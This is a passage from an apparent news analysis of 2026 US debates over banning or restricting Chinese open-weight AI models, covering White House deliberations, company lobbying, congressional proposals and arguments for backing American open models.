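In the following weeks the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury and commerce secretaries debated going further, with a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta opposed restrictions. Jensen Huang wrote his first post on X to defend open models.

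Many large technology companies backed an open letter against regulating open-weight models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later signed it. Most of the backers had a commercial interest. Microsoft and Google, for example, sell access to open models through their cloud services. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites another New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese models, even though OpenAI signed the letter. Both companies lose customers to cheaper Chinese models. Because nearly everyone in this dispute had money at stake, it is safer to judge the arguments than the motives.

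The White House had been leaning towards banning particular models, but by August it had set aside the tougher measures for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that the White House also told companies its new voluntary testing programme would exempt Chinese open-weight models.

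On 20 November 2026 the chairmen of the two House committees called for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure. Federal civilian agencies already exclude DeepSeek, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Reuters reported the same day that the administration was considering a milder measure, which would require companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether this had much support. Washington had still not restricted private companies' use of Chinese open models.

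A ban on Chinese models in federal systems is easy to defend, because a government can reasonably be strict about software that handles its secrets. A general ban would be harder to enforce, since people could still download the models, and it could make some users less safe. Airbnb uses Chinese models only through American providers, which keeps its data away from China. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warned that if regulation scared the big cloud companies away from Chinese models, start-ups would turn to "sketchier providers". Foreign customers of American clouds might move to Chinese ones, which would give Beijing more influence over them.

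A ban also wouldn't give Brazil or Indonesia a reason to prefer American AI. Uren would rather the government help create good American open models. A bill to promote them was moving through Congress in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Meta, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI already publish some, but the House committee found that none matched the Chinese models on both price and performance. Better ones could win back users at home and abroad, though once they were downloaded, Washington would have no more control over them than Beijing has over Chinese models.
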